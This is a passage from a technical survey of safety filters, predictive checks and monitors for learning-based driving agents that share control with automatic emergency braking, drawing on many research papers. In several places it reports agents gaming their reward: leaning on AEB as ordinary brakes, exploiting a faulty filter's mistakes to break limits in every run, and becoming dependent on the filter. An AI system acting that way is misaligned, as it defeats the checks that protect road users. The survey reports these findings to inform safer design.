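They call an action safe only if it is certain to lead to a state from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A *perfect filter* replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions alone. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and never changes, that every training run starts in a state from which permanent safety is possible, that the environment and the reward follow fixed rules, and that the reward is bounded.

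Under those assumptions, the agent never fails during training, and any learning method that would converge without the filter also converges with it. Most importantly, if the agent's score in training is within a margin ε of the best possible, its score on the road with the same filter is within ε of the best that any perfectly safe agent could achieve.

The proof is fairly short. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes a in state s, and Q(s, a) for the total future reward after carrying out a, with later rewards counting for less. Then in every state

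max of Q(s, φ(s, a)) over all actions a = max of Q(s, a) over safe actions a

The two sides are equal because the filter never outputs an unsafe action and can output any safe one, since the agent only has to propose it. In the running example, an agent that can propose braking at 0 to 8 m/s² ends up braking at 4.4 to 8 m/s², the same range a perfectly safe agent would have.

Since this holds in every state, the best achievable scores of the agent with a filter and the perfectly safe agent satisfy the same equation. That equation has only one solution because later rewards are discounted, so the two scores are equal. The filter also turns the same proposals into the same actions in training and on the road, so the agent earns the same reward in both.

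Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a small simulated robot with two driven wheels, called "Car". In one task it had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a square wall. One of their filters simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a backup policy, and allowed the action only if the robot could then come to a stop. With this filter, the robot had no violations in five training runs on each task. Its final score was about the same as an unfiltered agent's on the first task and clearly higher on the second. It also learned the second task faster, probably because it wasted less time hitting the wall.

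These results fit the theorem, but the setting was favourable because the walls and pillars never moved, so stopping was always safe. Stopping on a motorway is often unsafe.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will cause fewer overrides, which depends on whether overrides reduce its reward. Suppose an agent in a car with AEB is rewarded only for getting down the road quickly. If it brakes evenly from 20 m/s for the stopped car 60 m ahead, it covers the distance in 6 s. If it holds its speed and leaves the braking to AEB, it takes 4.4 s. The agent therefore scores higher by using AEB as its ordinary brakes, which is the opposite of what this approach is meant to achieve. To prevent this, the designer has to add a penalty for overrides or for harsh braking.

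When overrides interfere with the task, an agent can learn to avoid them unprompted. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the same kind of training to robots playing a touchdown game and describes policies that learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

### When the filter is wrong

Real filters are not perfect in the theorem's sense, and factory AEB can trigger too late or brake needlessly.

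An experiment in Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), *FAITH*, shows what an agent can learn from a faulty filter. A point moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward is highest 2 units away, which draws it towards the boundary. The researchers trained agents with either an exact filter or an approximate one that ignored the point's braking limit. Scores closer to zero are better.

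| Filter in training and testing | Score | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −219.4 | 100% |
| Approximate, cautious setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Approximate, permissive setting | −187.5 | 0% |

The agent lost reward with the cautious setting because the filter stopped it from using space that was safe. With the permissive setting, it got the best score of the three by breaking the limit in every run. Reinforcement learning favors any behavior that earns more reward, which in this case included exploiting the filter's mistakes.

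The same thing could happen in a car. If AEB fails to detect some kind of obstacle, an agent that trains with it gets no override there, and so no warning to slow down. A large penalty for crashes would help, but the agent would then be learning to avoid that obstacle by itself, as it would without AEB. An agent that has learned to go wherever AEB lets it will also tend to fail where AEB does, so the car loses much of the benefit of having two separate systems.

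A filter that is too restrictive is safer but limits what the agent can learn. If the filter always starts braking 76 m from a stopped car, the agent never experiences a late but safe lane change from 50 m, however good its steering is. Needless braking could also teach the agent bad habits. If the AEB system used in training tends to brake on bends where cars are parked on the shoulder, the agent may learn to drive very slowly around all such bends.

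### Three methods from October 2026

Three papers from October 2026 treat the relationship between the agent and the filter differently. Only two of them tested a wheeled vehicle, and both vehicles were simulated.

FAITH learns the filter along with the policy and needs no model of how the vehicle moves. One network estimates the worst harm that would follow from an action. Another changes the agent's proposed action as little as possible while keeping that estimate within a limit. The policy trains through this filter, and its reward covers only the task, with no penalty for corrections.

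Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a circling task with the same kind of toy car that Oh and colleagues used. It scored 19.2 on average, and every test run was safe. When they removed the filter from training but kept it in the tests, the score fell to 9.0 and the share of safe runs to 98.4%. Each version was trained only three times, and scores for the version trained without the filter varied a lot, but this is the most direct evidence that training with the filter helps an agent drive something like a car.

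When no safe action exists, FAITH's filter also moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. With this filter, a car that can no longer stop in time would normally brake as hard as possible, which Uber's 2018 software was designed not to do. The researchers showed this behaviour on a humanoid robot, which gave up its balance after a hard push and fell away from an area that represented a person. However, the filter is itself a learned network with no formal guarantee, so engineers could not verify it as they can a simpler safety system.

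Mohnot and colleagues' method, CoFiT, leaves the filter unchanged and retrains an existing policy to work with it. This is closer to the situation of a company that adds a driving agent to a car with factory AEB, but all the tests used humanoid robots.

The method gives the policy a short description of the nearest constraint, including how close it is, how fast the robot is approaching it, and which changes of action would lead away from it. It also supplies a history of recent corrections and penalises the policy for needing them. In simulation, the researchers measured how much of the time one of their two robot policies spent in violation:

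| Retraining | Time in violation |
|---|---|
| With the filter only | 19.3% |
| With the filter and penalties | 15.5% |
| With the filter and constraint information | 5.0% |
| With all three (CoFiT) | 1.7% |

Information about the constraint helped far more than penalties did. The second policy improved much less, from 14.2% to 11.3%. On the physical robot, the first policy needed five emergency stops in ten reaching trials without CoFiT and none with it. The second policy never needed a stop either way, but its average position error more than doubled with CoFiT, from 5.5 to 12.2 cm.

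For a car, this suggests that AEB should report to the agent what it is tracking and how close it is to triggering. Synergistic Simplex already sends the agent this kind of information, which is much better than leaving the agent to infer the trigger from past overrides.

The third method suits agents that learn by copying recorded driving, as many driving agents do. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, use the filter during training and then remove it. Their training alternates between one step that brings the policy closer to an expert's actions and several steps that bring it closer to the filter's corrected version of its own actions. They tested the result on a simulated racing car, without a filter:

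| Training | Runs with a violation | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 55 of 360 (15%) | 5.144 s |
| Copying the expert with its actions filtered | 24 of 360 (7%) | 5.189 s |
| Alternating steps | 7 of 720 (1%) | 5.139 s |

The middle row shows the obvious approach, which is to record a driver whose car has a working safety system and train an agent to copy that driving. The filtered expert had no violations, but small copying errors put its imitator over the limit in 7% of runs.

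Cao and Borrelli also prove that their method converges towards safe actions on the training data, but they report that racing doesn't meet the proof's conditions. The filter corrected only 6 to 7.5% of the states used in the safety steps, and most of the effect of each correction was on states that needed none. They attribute the improvement to the safer driving data that the policy collected as it trained. Violations in 1% of runs would still be far too many on a public road, and Cao and Borrelli recommend keeping a filter as a fallback.

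### What happens when the filter changes or fails

An agent that has always driven with a filter may come to depend on it. In the reward table above, an agent without the penalty can keep proposing no braking, and the filter still slows the car. If the filter then fails, the car hits the obstacle three seconds later at 20 m/s.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested for this by switching off the drone's filter after training. The maximum score is 250.

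| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |

With a light penalty, the agent was almost useless without the filter. A weight of 10 removed nearly all of this dependence on average and gave a score less than 2% below the best, although results without the filter still varied considerably between runs. A designer who looked only at the middle column would choose a weight of 1 and not see that the agent depended on the filter.

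Even the heavily penalised agents broke the safety limits once the filter was off, though less often. A strong penalty therefore keeps the agent competent, but the agent still cannot replace the filter.

Penalties don't always work, either. In experiments with a snake game, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared agents trained with and without a *shield*, a filter that blocks unsafe moves. When the shield was off, the agent trained without one did best, outperforming even agents that had lost 100 points for every blocked move. One possible reason is that the shield blocks a move well before the crash it might lead to, so the agent never experiences the connection between the two. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also found agents "overly reliant" on a shield when it was suddenly switched off. Its remedy, which is reasonable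 in a simulator but not on a public road, is to apply the shield less and less often towards the end of training so that the agent experiences the results of its own mistakes.

*ShieldNN* (2020) has the closest test to ordinary driving, using a filter that keeps a simulated vehicle a set distance from obstacles. Agents that trained with the filter hit the kerb more often than one that trained without it, both during training and afterwards. Adapting to a filter that guards against one hazard can apparently make an agent worse at avoiding another.

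Researchers have studied changing the filter less than removing it. Zhang and colleagues kept a trained policy but replaced their filter network with a search over about 1,000 possible actions, using the same estimate of harm. On the toy car, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 96.9%, and the score hardly changed. The replacement was a mild change, since both filters were meant to enforce the same limit. *Turning Safety into Competence* calls it critical to use the same filter in training and afterwards.

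That is hard to guarantee in a car. A software update can change when AEB triggers, dirt can cover a sensor, a driver can switch AEB off, and the agent's own steering might suppress AEB. No published experiment appears to have trained a driving agent with a production AEB system and then altered or disabled that system, so the size of this risk in a real car is unknown.

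## Can a conflict be predicted while the car is moving?

Even an agent trained alongside automatic emergency braking (AEB) will sometimes act in ways that lead AEB to override it, and a software update after training can change the conditions that trigger AEB. A *predictive check* runs the agent's current plan forward in time while the car is moving and reports whether the plan will trigger the collision-avoidance system or end in a crash. With a second or two of warning, the agent may be able to brake gently or change lanes before AEB has to act.

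### The basic check

The check needs the agent's plan, a forecast of where other road users will go, and a copy of the AEB trigger rule. Each time the agent produces a plan, the software follows these steps:

1. Read the car's planned position and speed at every tenth of a second.
2. Predict where each other road user will be at the same moments. The simplest forecast assumes that everyone keeps their present speed and direction.
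3. Starting with the earliest moment, calculate the time to collision with each obstacle and compare it with the AEB trigger. Also test whether the car's outline overlaps anything.
4. At the first trigger or overlap, stop and report the obstacle, the type of event and the time left.
5. If the plan ends without a trigger or an overlap, pass it.

In the running example, the agent plans to hold 20 m/s with a stopped car 60 m ahead, and AEB triggers at a time to collision of 1.4 s.

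| Time from now | Gap | Time to collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 3.0 s | Continue |
| 0.5 s | 50 m | 2.5 s | Continue |
| 1.0 s | 40 m | 2.0 s | Continue |
| 1.5 s | 30 m | 1.5 s | Continue |
| 1.6 s | 28 m | 1.4 s | AEB triggers |

The check predicts an override in 1.6 s. A check for crashes alone would pass a 2.5 s plan, because the crash is 3 s away, after the plan ends.

A plan can also avoid the crash and still trigger AEB. Suppose the left lane is empty and the agent begins a lane change now, at a steady 20 m/s. The manoeuvre takes 2.5 s and 50 m, so the car is fully in the left lane 10 m before it reaches the stopped car. But after 1.6 s the gap along the road is 28 m. If the AEB system treats the stopped car as a hazard until the agent's car has left the lane, it brakes during the lane change.

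An AEB system that allows for steering might not trigger. If the lanes are 3.5 m apart and the car steers evenly out and back, it has moved about 2.6 m sideways after 1.6 s, so two cars 1.8 m wide no longer overlap. The check is right only if its copy of the trigger rule also allows for steering in the same way, and a company that adds its own agent to another maker's car may not know this detail.

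Even ordinary braking can trigger the example's AEB. If the agent brakes evenly at 3.4 m/s² to stop 2 m behind the obstacle, the time to collision falls because the gap shrinks proportionally faster than the speed. After 3.5 s, the car is 11 m from the obstacle and moving at 7.9 m/s, so the time to collision is 1.4 s. If the agent instead brakes at 3.6 m/s² to stop 4 m short, the time to collision never falls below about 1.5 s. A production system would probably use a lower threshold at low speed, but the agent still needs its value.

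### Responding to a warning

The simplest response is to slow down immediately. Stopping short of the obstacle takes a deceleration of 3.3 m/s² if the agent brakes now, 4 m/s² if it waits half a second and 5 m/s² if it waits a full second.

The agent can also make a new plan, such as a lane change, which the software checks in the same way. In the example, an agent that plans every half second has about three more attempts before AEB triggers, and each failed attempt leaves less room for the next.

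If the plan is already safe, it is better to send it to the safety system, so that AEB doesn't brake during a sound lane change. The robotaxi company Zoox holds a patent on such an arrangement, *Collision avoidance system with trajectory validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2021). The abstract (also in longform.social's *COLLISION AVOIDANCE SYSTEM WITH TRAJECTORY VALIDATION*, 2022) describes a primary system that sends a secondary system its intended path and a contingent one, such as one that slows the car. The secondary system tests the paths for collisions and selects the intended one if it is valid. It can also check whether a path fits the car's current position and physical capability, so that it doesn't approve a plan the car isn't following.

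Zoox (2026) describes an extra layer in its robotaxis that independently checks the main system's planned path for collisions. According to The Next Web (2026), this layer runs its own perception and can veto the path.

Because AEB perceives the road separately, the software can miss a conflict when the agent has misread the road. If the agent has classed the stopped car as roadside clutter, a check against the agent's list of obstacles will pass the plan, and AEB will brake 1.6 s later without warning. To predict that override, the software has to repeat the check with the obstacles AEB has detected. It should also use AEB's estimate of the car's path, which would let it predict the needless stop in the earlier bend example.

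### Covering every possible motion

The basic check can also fail because another driver brakes or cuts in unexpectedly. A *reachable set* allows for this by including every place a road user could occupy at a given moment, within stated limits on their behaviour. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) treat a plan as safe if the space the car will occupy never overlaps the space anyone else could occupy. They demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

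Reachable sets grow quickly. Suppose a car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s and could brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s². Its possible positions span 5 m after one second and 40 m after three, because by then it may have stopped after 14 m or travelled 54 m. Pek and Althoff note in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* that a check against such sets may often reject the agent's plans and leave the car without an approved one.

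The computation needed also varies with the number of nearby road users. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff therefore start with a quick, cautious answer from a coarse model and refine it for as long as time allows.

### Covering only likely motions

Ruling out motions that the other driver is unlikely to make can reduce needless interventions. Li, Sun and colleagues (2020) do this in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* by working backwards from a crash. Their *backward reachable tube* contains every combination of positions, headings and speeds from which the other car could force a collision, even if the agent's car responded perfectly. The agent drives while the cars are outside the tube, and a safety controller takes over the steering and speed when they reach its edge.

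The tube is smaller if the other car has fewer options. Li and colleagues used paths predicted by software trained on real traffic to define six driving modes: slowing, holding speed, accelerating, turning left, turning right and going round a roundabout. Each mode has its own limits on acceleration and turning, and so its own tube. For example, a driver who is turning left is unlikely to suddenly turn right. If the predicted path fits none of the modes, the software uses a worst-case tube that includes everything the other car could physically do.

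Each tube takes hours to compute, so the researchers calculated them in advance. While driving, the software predicts the other car's path, identifies the mode and looks up the answer in a table.

The simulations covered three cases at a T-junction and three at a roundabout, with 10 or 20 runs of each. Without a safety controller, the cars came within half a metre of each other in 32 runs. This happened in one run with the worst-case tube and two with the predicted tubes, so the smaller predicted tubes were almost as safe. The next table shows how far the safety controller moved the car from its planned path.

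| Case | Average, worst-case tube | Average, predicted tube | Maximum, worst-case tube | Maximum, predicted tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction 1 | 2.01 m | 3.39 m | 4.02 m | 16.70 m |
| T-junction 2 | 2.10 m | 1.78 m | 5.81 m | 3.32 m |
| T-junction 3 | 1.82 m | 1.45 m | 3.53 m | 2.98 m |
| Roundabout 1 | 2.81 m | 2.32 m | 4.60 m | 3.96 m |
| Roundabout 2 | 4.70 m | 2.95 m | 16.62 m | 7.17 m |
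| Roundabout 3 | 2.36 m | 1.90 m | 5.05 m | 4.33 m |

Prediction reduced the disturbance in five of the six cases. It also cut the time the controller spent avoiding the other car by more than a third in the second roundabout case and by a fifth in the third T-junction case. In three other cases, that time fell by 12% or less.

The exception is the first T-junction case, in which two protective systems conflicted. The safety controller steered the car away from an oncoming vehicle and towards the kerb. A separate kerb-avoidance controller then took over and kept steering the car away from its route.

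The test conditions were very favourable. The agent's car had a target speed of only 2 m/s, and the other car always did exactly what the software predicted. On the road, the safety guarantee depends on how accurate the forecast is. Li and colleagues calculate the probability that the guarantee holds by multiplying the probability of the predicted path by the probability that the path belongs to the chosen mode. If those are 90% and 80%, the guarantee has a 72% chance of holding, which is far too low for a system meant to prevent crashes.

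### Keeping a verified escape

Pek and Althoff keep the full reachable sets but require less of the agent's plan. The car may follow the plan only while it has a *fail-safe trajectory*, an escape manoeuvre that avoids every legal motion of every other road user and ends in a state where the car can remain safe, such as a standstill. The software works as follows:

1. Calculate everywhere that other road users could legally go.
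2. Find the *time-to-react*, which is how long the car can follow the agent's plan before the last escape disappears.
3. Plan an escape from that point, by braking if that is enough and otherwise by swerving into the next lane.
4. If an escape exists, approve the first part of the agent's plan with the escape attached. If not, continue with the last approved plan and its escape.

The proof that this works starts with the car at a standstill, which counts as safe. At each later step, the car either gets a new plan with an escape or still has the escape from its previous plan. It therefore always has an escape, as long as other people obey the law and the software's picture of the road is correct.

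In the running example, suppose the car can brake or steer at up to 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 s. Stopping takes 6 m during the delay and 25 m of braking, or 31 m in total. To swerve, the car has to move 3.5 m sideways, which takes

√(2 × 3.5 / 8) + 0.3 ≈ 1.24 s

and about 25 m of road. (The formula ends with the car still moving sideways, so a real swerve needs somewhat more room.) The car must therefore begin braking within 1.45 s or swerving within about 1.8 s.

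But AEB triggers after 1.6 s, before the last moment to swerve. If the verified escape is a late swerve, AEB's braking could use up the grip the swerve needs. The proof doesn't account for another system braking, so a car with factory AEB would also have to check the escape manoeuvre against the AEB trigger.

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the agent with a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The BMW drove towards a foam dummy car and stopped just in front of it. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

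To measure needless interventions, the researchers recorded four drives through dense traffic around Munich and checked the human driver's inputs afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, the software failed to approve 101 of 6,157 inputs, or 1.64%. The researchers judged 47 of these failures justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely, and the other 54 needless. The most common cause of the needless failures was that the software lacked right-of-way rules, and solver errors caused 14.

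Needless interventions were more frequent than their rate of 0.87% of checks suggests, because the software checked about four times a second. The longest lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by 30%. Even if all of them had lasted that long, there would have been at least seven in a drive of roughly 23 minutes.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident while others obey the traffic rules. In critical situations recorded in real traffic, the car executed only safe paths, even when its planner was unaware of other road users.

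The limit to legal behavior matters because people sometimes cross away from a crosswalk, as Elaine Herzberg did in Tempe. Pek and Althoff's predictions adjust when a road user breaks a rule, but they have to adjust while the car can still avoid a collision.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes an arbiter that also uses fail-safe trajectories. Each driving behaviour must supply one along with its plan, and the arbiter checks that trajectory against the worst-case motions of other road users.

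### Estimating the agent's own risk

A trigger based on time to collision cannot distinguish an agent that is about to brake from one that has missed the danger, so it can intervene needlessly with the first and too late with the second. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents an early solution, a safeguard that estimates how well the particular agent will cope.

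At each decision, the safeguard simulates 1,200 possible futures, looking up to 12 steps of 0.75 s ahead. It begins by letting the agent's own driving rules control the simulated car. If the results look risky, it explores alternatives such as hard braking or a lane change. Each step without a crash earns 5 points, and each later step counts 5% less than the one before. The safeguard intervenes when

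score of the best alternative − score of the agent > 1

A future with no crash scores 46 points, and one with a crash after 3 s scores 18.5. If an alternative would avoid that crash, the safeguard therefore intervenes once the agent crashes in about 4% of the simulated futures. This threshold rises to about 17% for a crash 7.5 s away.

Cao and colleagues compared this safeguard with two others. One brakes at the safe distance defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and the other assumes worst-case motions and can also change lanes. Each row of the table covers 15,000 simulated motorway runs in deliberately aggressive traffic.

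| Agent | Safeguard | Collisions | Interventions per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | RSS, braking only | 61 | 92.6 |
| Stays in lane | Adaptive, braking only | 54 | 58.3 |
| Stays in lane | Worst-case, braking and lane changes | 66 | 96.3 |
| Stays in lane | Adaptive, braking and lane changes | 43 | 51.0 |
| Changes lanes | Worst-case, braking and lane changes | 106 | 167.7 |
| Changes lanes | Adaptive, braking and lane changes | 78 | 80.5 |

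The adaptive safeguard cut interventions by 37% to 52% without increasing collisions. The difference between 61 and 54 collisions could easily be due to chance, but the other two reductions are more convincing.

The benefit would probably be smaller on the road, for two reasons. The safeguard's simulations used the same kind of driver model as the test traffic, so they predicted what other cars might do unusually well. The agents were also short formulas that a computer can run thousands of times a second. To simulate a neural network that drives from camera images, the safeguard would have to generate new images at every step of every simulated future.

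### A learned risk monitor

A monitor can avoid that extra computation by reusing calculations the agent has already made. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such monitor, RiskMonitor, built for several learned driving agents, including UniAD.

Before UniAD outputs its plan, it represents the plan and each nearby road user as lists of numbers. RiskMonitor, a small network, takes these lists and the other road users' predicted positions relative to the car over the next 3 s, and estimates the probability of a collision. For training, a plan was labelled a collision if it would have brought the car within 1 m of where another road user actually went. Training RiskMonitor did not change UniAD.

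The researchers then let the monitor control the brakes in a simulator that generates realistic camera images of dangerous situations. Once the risk passed a threshold, the car braked to a stop at up to 6 m/s². They compared two versions of RiskMonitor with a simple rule, similar to the basic check, that braked if UniAD's plan overlapped its own forecast of another road user. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

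| Situation | UniAD alone | Overlap rule | RiskMonitor without relative positions | Full RiskMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The full monitor cut collisions from 63.9% to 23.7%, but the simple rule achieved about three-quarters of that reduction. The two performed almost equally well for a stationary obstacle, as in the running example. The learned monitor was most useful against fast oncoming vehicles, where the rule hardly helped.

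False alarms are the main weakness. Every simulated situation was dangerous, so the test did not penalize needless braking. When the researchers set the thresholds, the full monitor flagged 6% to 20% of the safe moments in their validation runs.

Xiong and colleagues measured false alarms more realistically on 50 minutes of recorded driving, using four different agents. With one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor detected only 34% to 54% of the episodes in which a plan came too close to another road user. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. These episodes include near misses and are far more common than real crashes, but no driver would accept a car that braked needlessly every 30 seconds. They say that their results don't establish that the monitor is ready for use, and that measuring a rate such as one false alarm per hour would take much longer recordings.

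The monitor also depends on what the agent has detected. Between 11% and 21% of the predicted collisions involved an object that the agent had missed. With the threshold set to flag 10% of safe moments, the monitor caught 79% of UniAD's collisions with detected objects but only 17.5% of those with missed objects. With another agent, VAD, it caught 70% of collisions with detected objects and 75% of those with missed objects. VAD's internal numbers apparently contain some information about objects missing from its list of detections, whereas UniAD passes on information only about the objects it is tracking.

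### Limiting needless overrides

Engineers usually try to prove that a filter will catch danger. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, also set a limit on how readily it overrides the agent. Their filter, from April 2026, works like this:

1. Simulate the agent's command for one time step.
2. From the resulting position, generate N random sequences of future commands and simulate each one.
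3. If at least one sequence stays safe, carry out the agent's command and store the safest sequence as a backup.
4. If none does, override the agent with the next command from the stored backup.

If the filter finds no safe sequence, either there are hardly any or it was unlucky. The more sequences it tries, the less likely bad luck becomes. Park and colleagues prove that if

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1)

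then, with a probability of at least 1 − β, an override means that no more than a share ε of the possible samples were safe. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 757 sequences.

The formula calls for more samples than necessary. If more than 10% of possible samples were safe, the chance that 350 independent samples would all be unsafe is below 0.9³⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶. A designer could therefore get the same guarantee with less than half the computation.

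The guarantee has a more serious limit, because it covers only the kinds of sequences the filter tends to generate. If the only safe manoeuvre is a swerve that the filter almost never generates, the filter can override a good plan without breaking the guarantee. Park and colleagues therefore guide the sampling towards several groups of safe manoeuvres. In a test with a small robot among obstacles, this filter intervened at 4,672 starting positions, compared with 5,730 for a filter that concentrated on one group. Trying ten times as many sequences reduced the figure only to 4,549, so the variety of the samples mattered more than their number.

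They also tested the filter on a learned agent that coordinated several cars at a junction without traffic lights, with 100 runs for each number of cars.

| Number of cars | Runs with a collision, no filter | Runs with a collision, filter on | Runs with an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 12% | 0% | 21% |
| 5 | 15% | 0% | 38% |

The filter prevented every collision, but with five cars it also intervened in at least 23 runs that would have ended safely without it. A safe continuation apparently existed in those runs, but the filter's samples didn't include it. The test was simpler than real traffic because one agent controlled all the cars and the filter didn't have to predict what other drivers would do.

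### How the methods compare

The tests counted needless interventions in different ways, so the figures in this table show the scale of the problem for each method but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | How far ahead it looks | Needless interventions in tests | Computing while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic check | To the end of the plan | One false alarm a minute when detecting 46% to 68% of episodes (overlap rule) | A few hundred comparisons |
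| Prediction-based reachability | Until an escape is no longer certain | Less disturbance than the worst case in five of six cases | A path forecast and a table look-up |
| Fail-safe trajectories | 5 s from the start of the escape | 0.87% of checks in the worst drive | About 36 ms |
| Adaptive safeguard | 9 s | 51 to 81 interventions per 1,000 km, including justified ones | 1,200 simulated futures |
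| Learned risk monitor | 3 s | One false alarm every two minutes when detecting 34% to 54% of episodes | A few small networks |
| Sampling filter | At least the car's stopping time | At least 4 to 23 per 100 runs | 757 simulated futures |

Looking further ahead doesn't always give an earlier warning. Fail-safe planning looks far enough ahead to cover a long escape maneuver but is designed to start it at the last moment, which makes interventions rare but abrupt. The basic check can warn as soon as the end of the plan would trigger AEB. For the stopped car in the example, a 2.5 s plan gives up to 2.5 s of warning before AEB acts.

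This suggests different uses for the methods. A false alarm from the basic check does little harm if the agent responds by replanning or easing off the accelerator, so the check can use a sensitive threshold. A method that takes over the brakes needs much stronger evidence. Fail-safe trajectories have the best evidence because they come with a proof and Pek and Althoff tested them in a real car. They can also be calculated fast enough for regular use, in less than half the 0.08 s that AutoAgent0 took to check its plans.

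Almost all of these methods rely on correct perception. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view, and Li and colleagues assume accurate positions and speeds for both cars. The adaptive safeguard allows for noisy measurements but depends on detecting every vehicle within 100 m. If the sensors miss a stopped car, a plan that drives straight into it passes a proof based on their data. RiskMonitor can sometimes detect such a case from traces inside the agent, but it performed worst with UniAD, the only agent whose brakes it controlled.

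A checker with its own perception, like Zoox's, is the more dependable remedy, though it can make mistakes of its own.

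## Can conflicts be found before the car is on the road?

A check that runs while the car is moving has only a second or two to prevent a conflict. During development, engineers can search for conflicts with methods that take hours or days to run, and they have time to change the design if they find one.

### Functions that work alone and fail together

Software engineers call a unit of functionality, such as cruise control or AEB, a *feature*. A *feature interaction* occurs when one feature changes the behaviour of another. Some interactions are deliberate, but others cause failures even though each feature works properly by itself.

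Telephone networks have long had this problem. *Modelling Feature Interactions in the Automotive Domain* (Juarez-Dominguez, Day and Joyce, 2008) describes a subscriber who blocks calls to a certain number and also uses call forwarding. If forwarding sends a call to the blocked number, it defeats the blocking, although neither feature has a fault. *Detection of Feature Interactions in Automotive Active Safety Features* (Juarez Dominguez, 2012) gives an example from cars. One feature unlocks the doors after a crash so that the occupants can get out, and another keeps them locked against thieves. A thief may be able to open a parked car by hitting its front.

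A clash between a driving agent and AEB is a feature interaction, a kind of problem that the car industry's traditional methods are poorly suited to finding. Failure modes and effects analysis, for instance, is used to work out what happens when an individual feature fails, but in a feature interaction every feature may be doing what its designers intended. Suppliers also develop many features separately and often give the carmaker a specification that doesn't show how the software works internally.

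The number of possible combinations also makes conflicts hard to find. Juarez Dominguez cites a count of about 270 driver-level functions in a premium car, which make 36,315 pairs. Larger groups can interact too, and Atlee (2013) notes that the number of potential interactions therefore grows exponentially with the number of features. Vogelsang and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems*, call such interactions a major source of faulty behaviour in car software.

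When Juarez Dominguez visited General Motors' research group, experts there looked for interactions by meeting and listing the combinations they thought could be dangerous. They had no way to tell when the list was complete.

### Listing unsafe pairs of commands

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) gives that kind of discussion a fixed procedure. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain how to use it on real projects, and Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, summarise it in five steps:

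1. Define the accidents and hazards to prevent.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows what each controller commands and what information it receives.
3. Identify the *unsafe control actions*, the commands that could lead to a hazard.
4. Work out what could cause each one.
5. Write safety requirements that rule them out.

A command can be unsafe because the controller fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong situation, or ends it too early or too late. For AEB's brake command, the expert analysis that Qi and colleagues used as their baseline lists failing to brake, braking without a collision risk, braking too late, and braking for too long or not long enough.

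That analysis covers AEB by itself. Placke, Thomas and Suo (2015), in *Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA*, extended the method to unsafe combinations of commands from one or more controllers. For a driving agent and AEB, such a list might begin like this:

| Agent's command | AEB's command | When the combination is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | Brake hard | A stopped car is in the lane, and the brakes follow the agent |
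| Hold speed | Brake hard | The lane is clear with traffic close behind, and the brakes follow AEB |
| Hold speed | None | A stopped car is in the lane, and both systems have missed it |
| Change lanes | Brake hard | Braking uses up the grip that the steering needs |
| Brake gently | Brake hard | An emergency stop is necessary, and the brakes follow the gentler request |
| Accelerate | Release the brakes | The car ahead is still slower, so the gap closes again |

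The pair "hold speed" and "brake hard" appears twice because it can be dangerous for opposite reasons, so no fixed rule for which command takes priority removes both dangers. A program that searched only for contradictory commands would never find the case in which neither system detects the stopped car.

Listing every combination of commands soon becomes impractical. Ten systems with three commands each have 405 pairs of commands from different systems, and analysts would have to consider each pair in many traffic situations. Placke and colleagues designed their method to find potentially unsafe scenarios without a complete list. In their example, a car with adaptive cruise control is stopped at a traffic light. Auto Hold keeps the brakes on, and Engine Idle Stop switches off the engine. When the car ahead pulls away, cruise control requests acceleration, but the brakes may still be on and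 the engine off.

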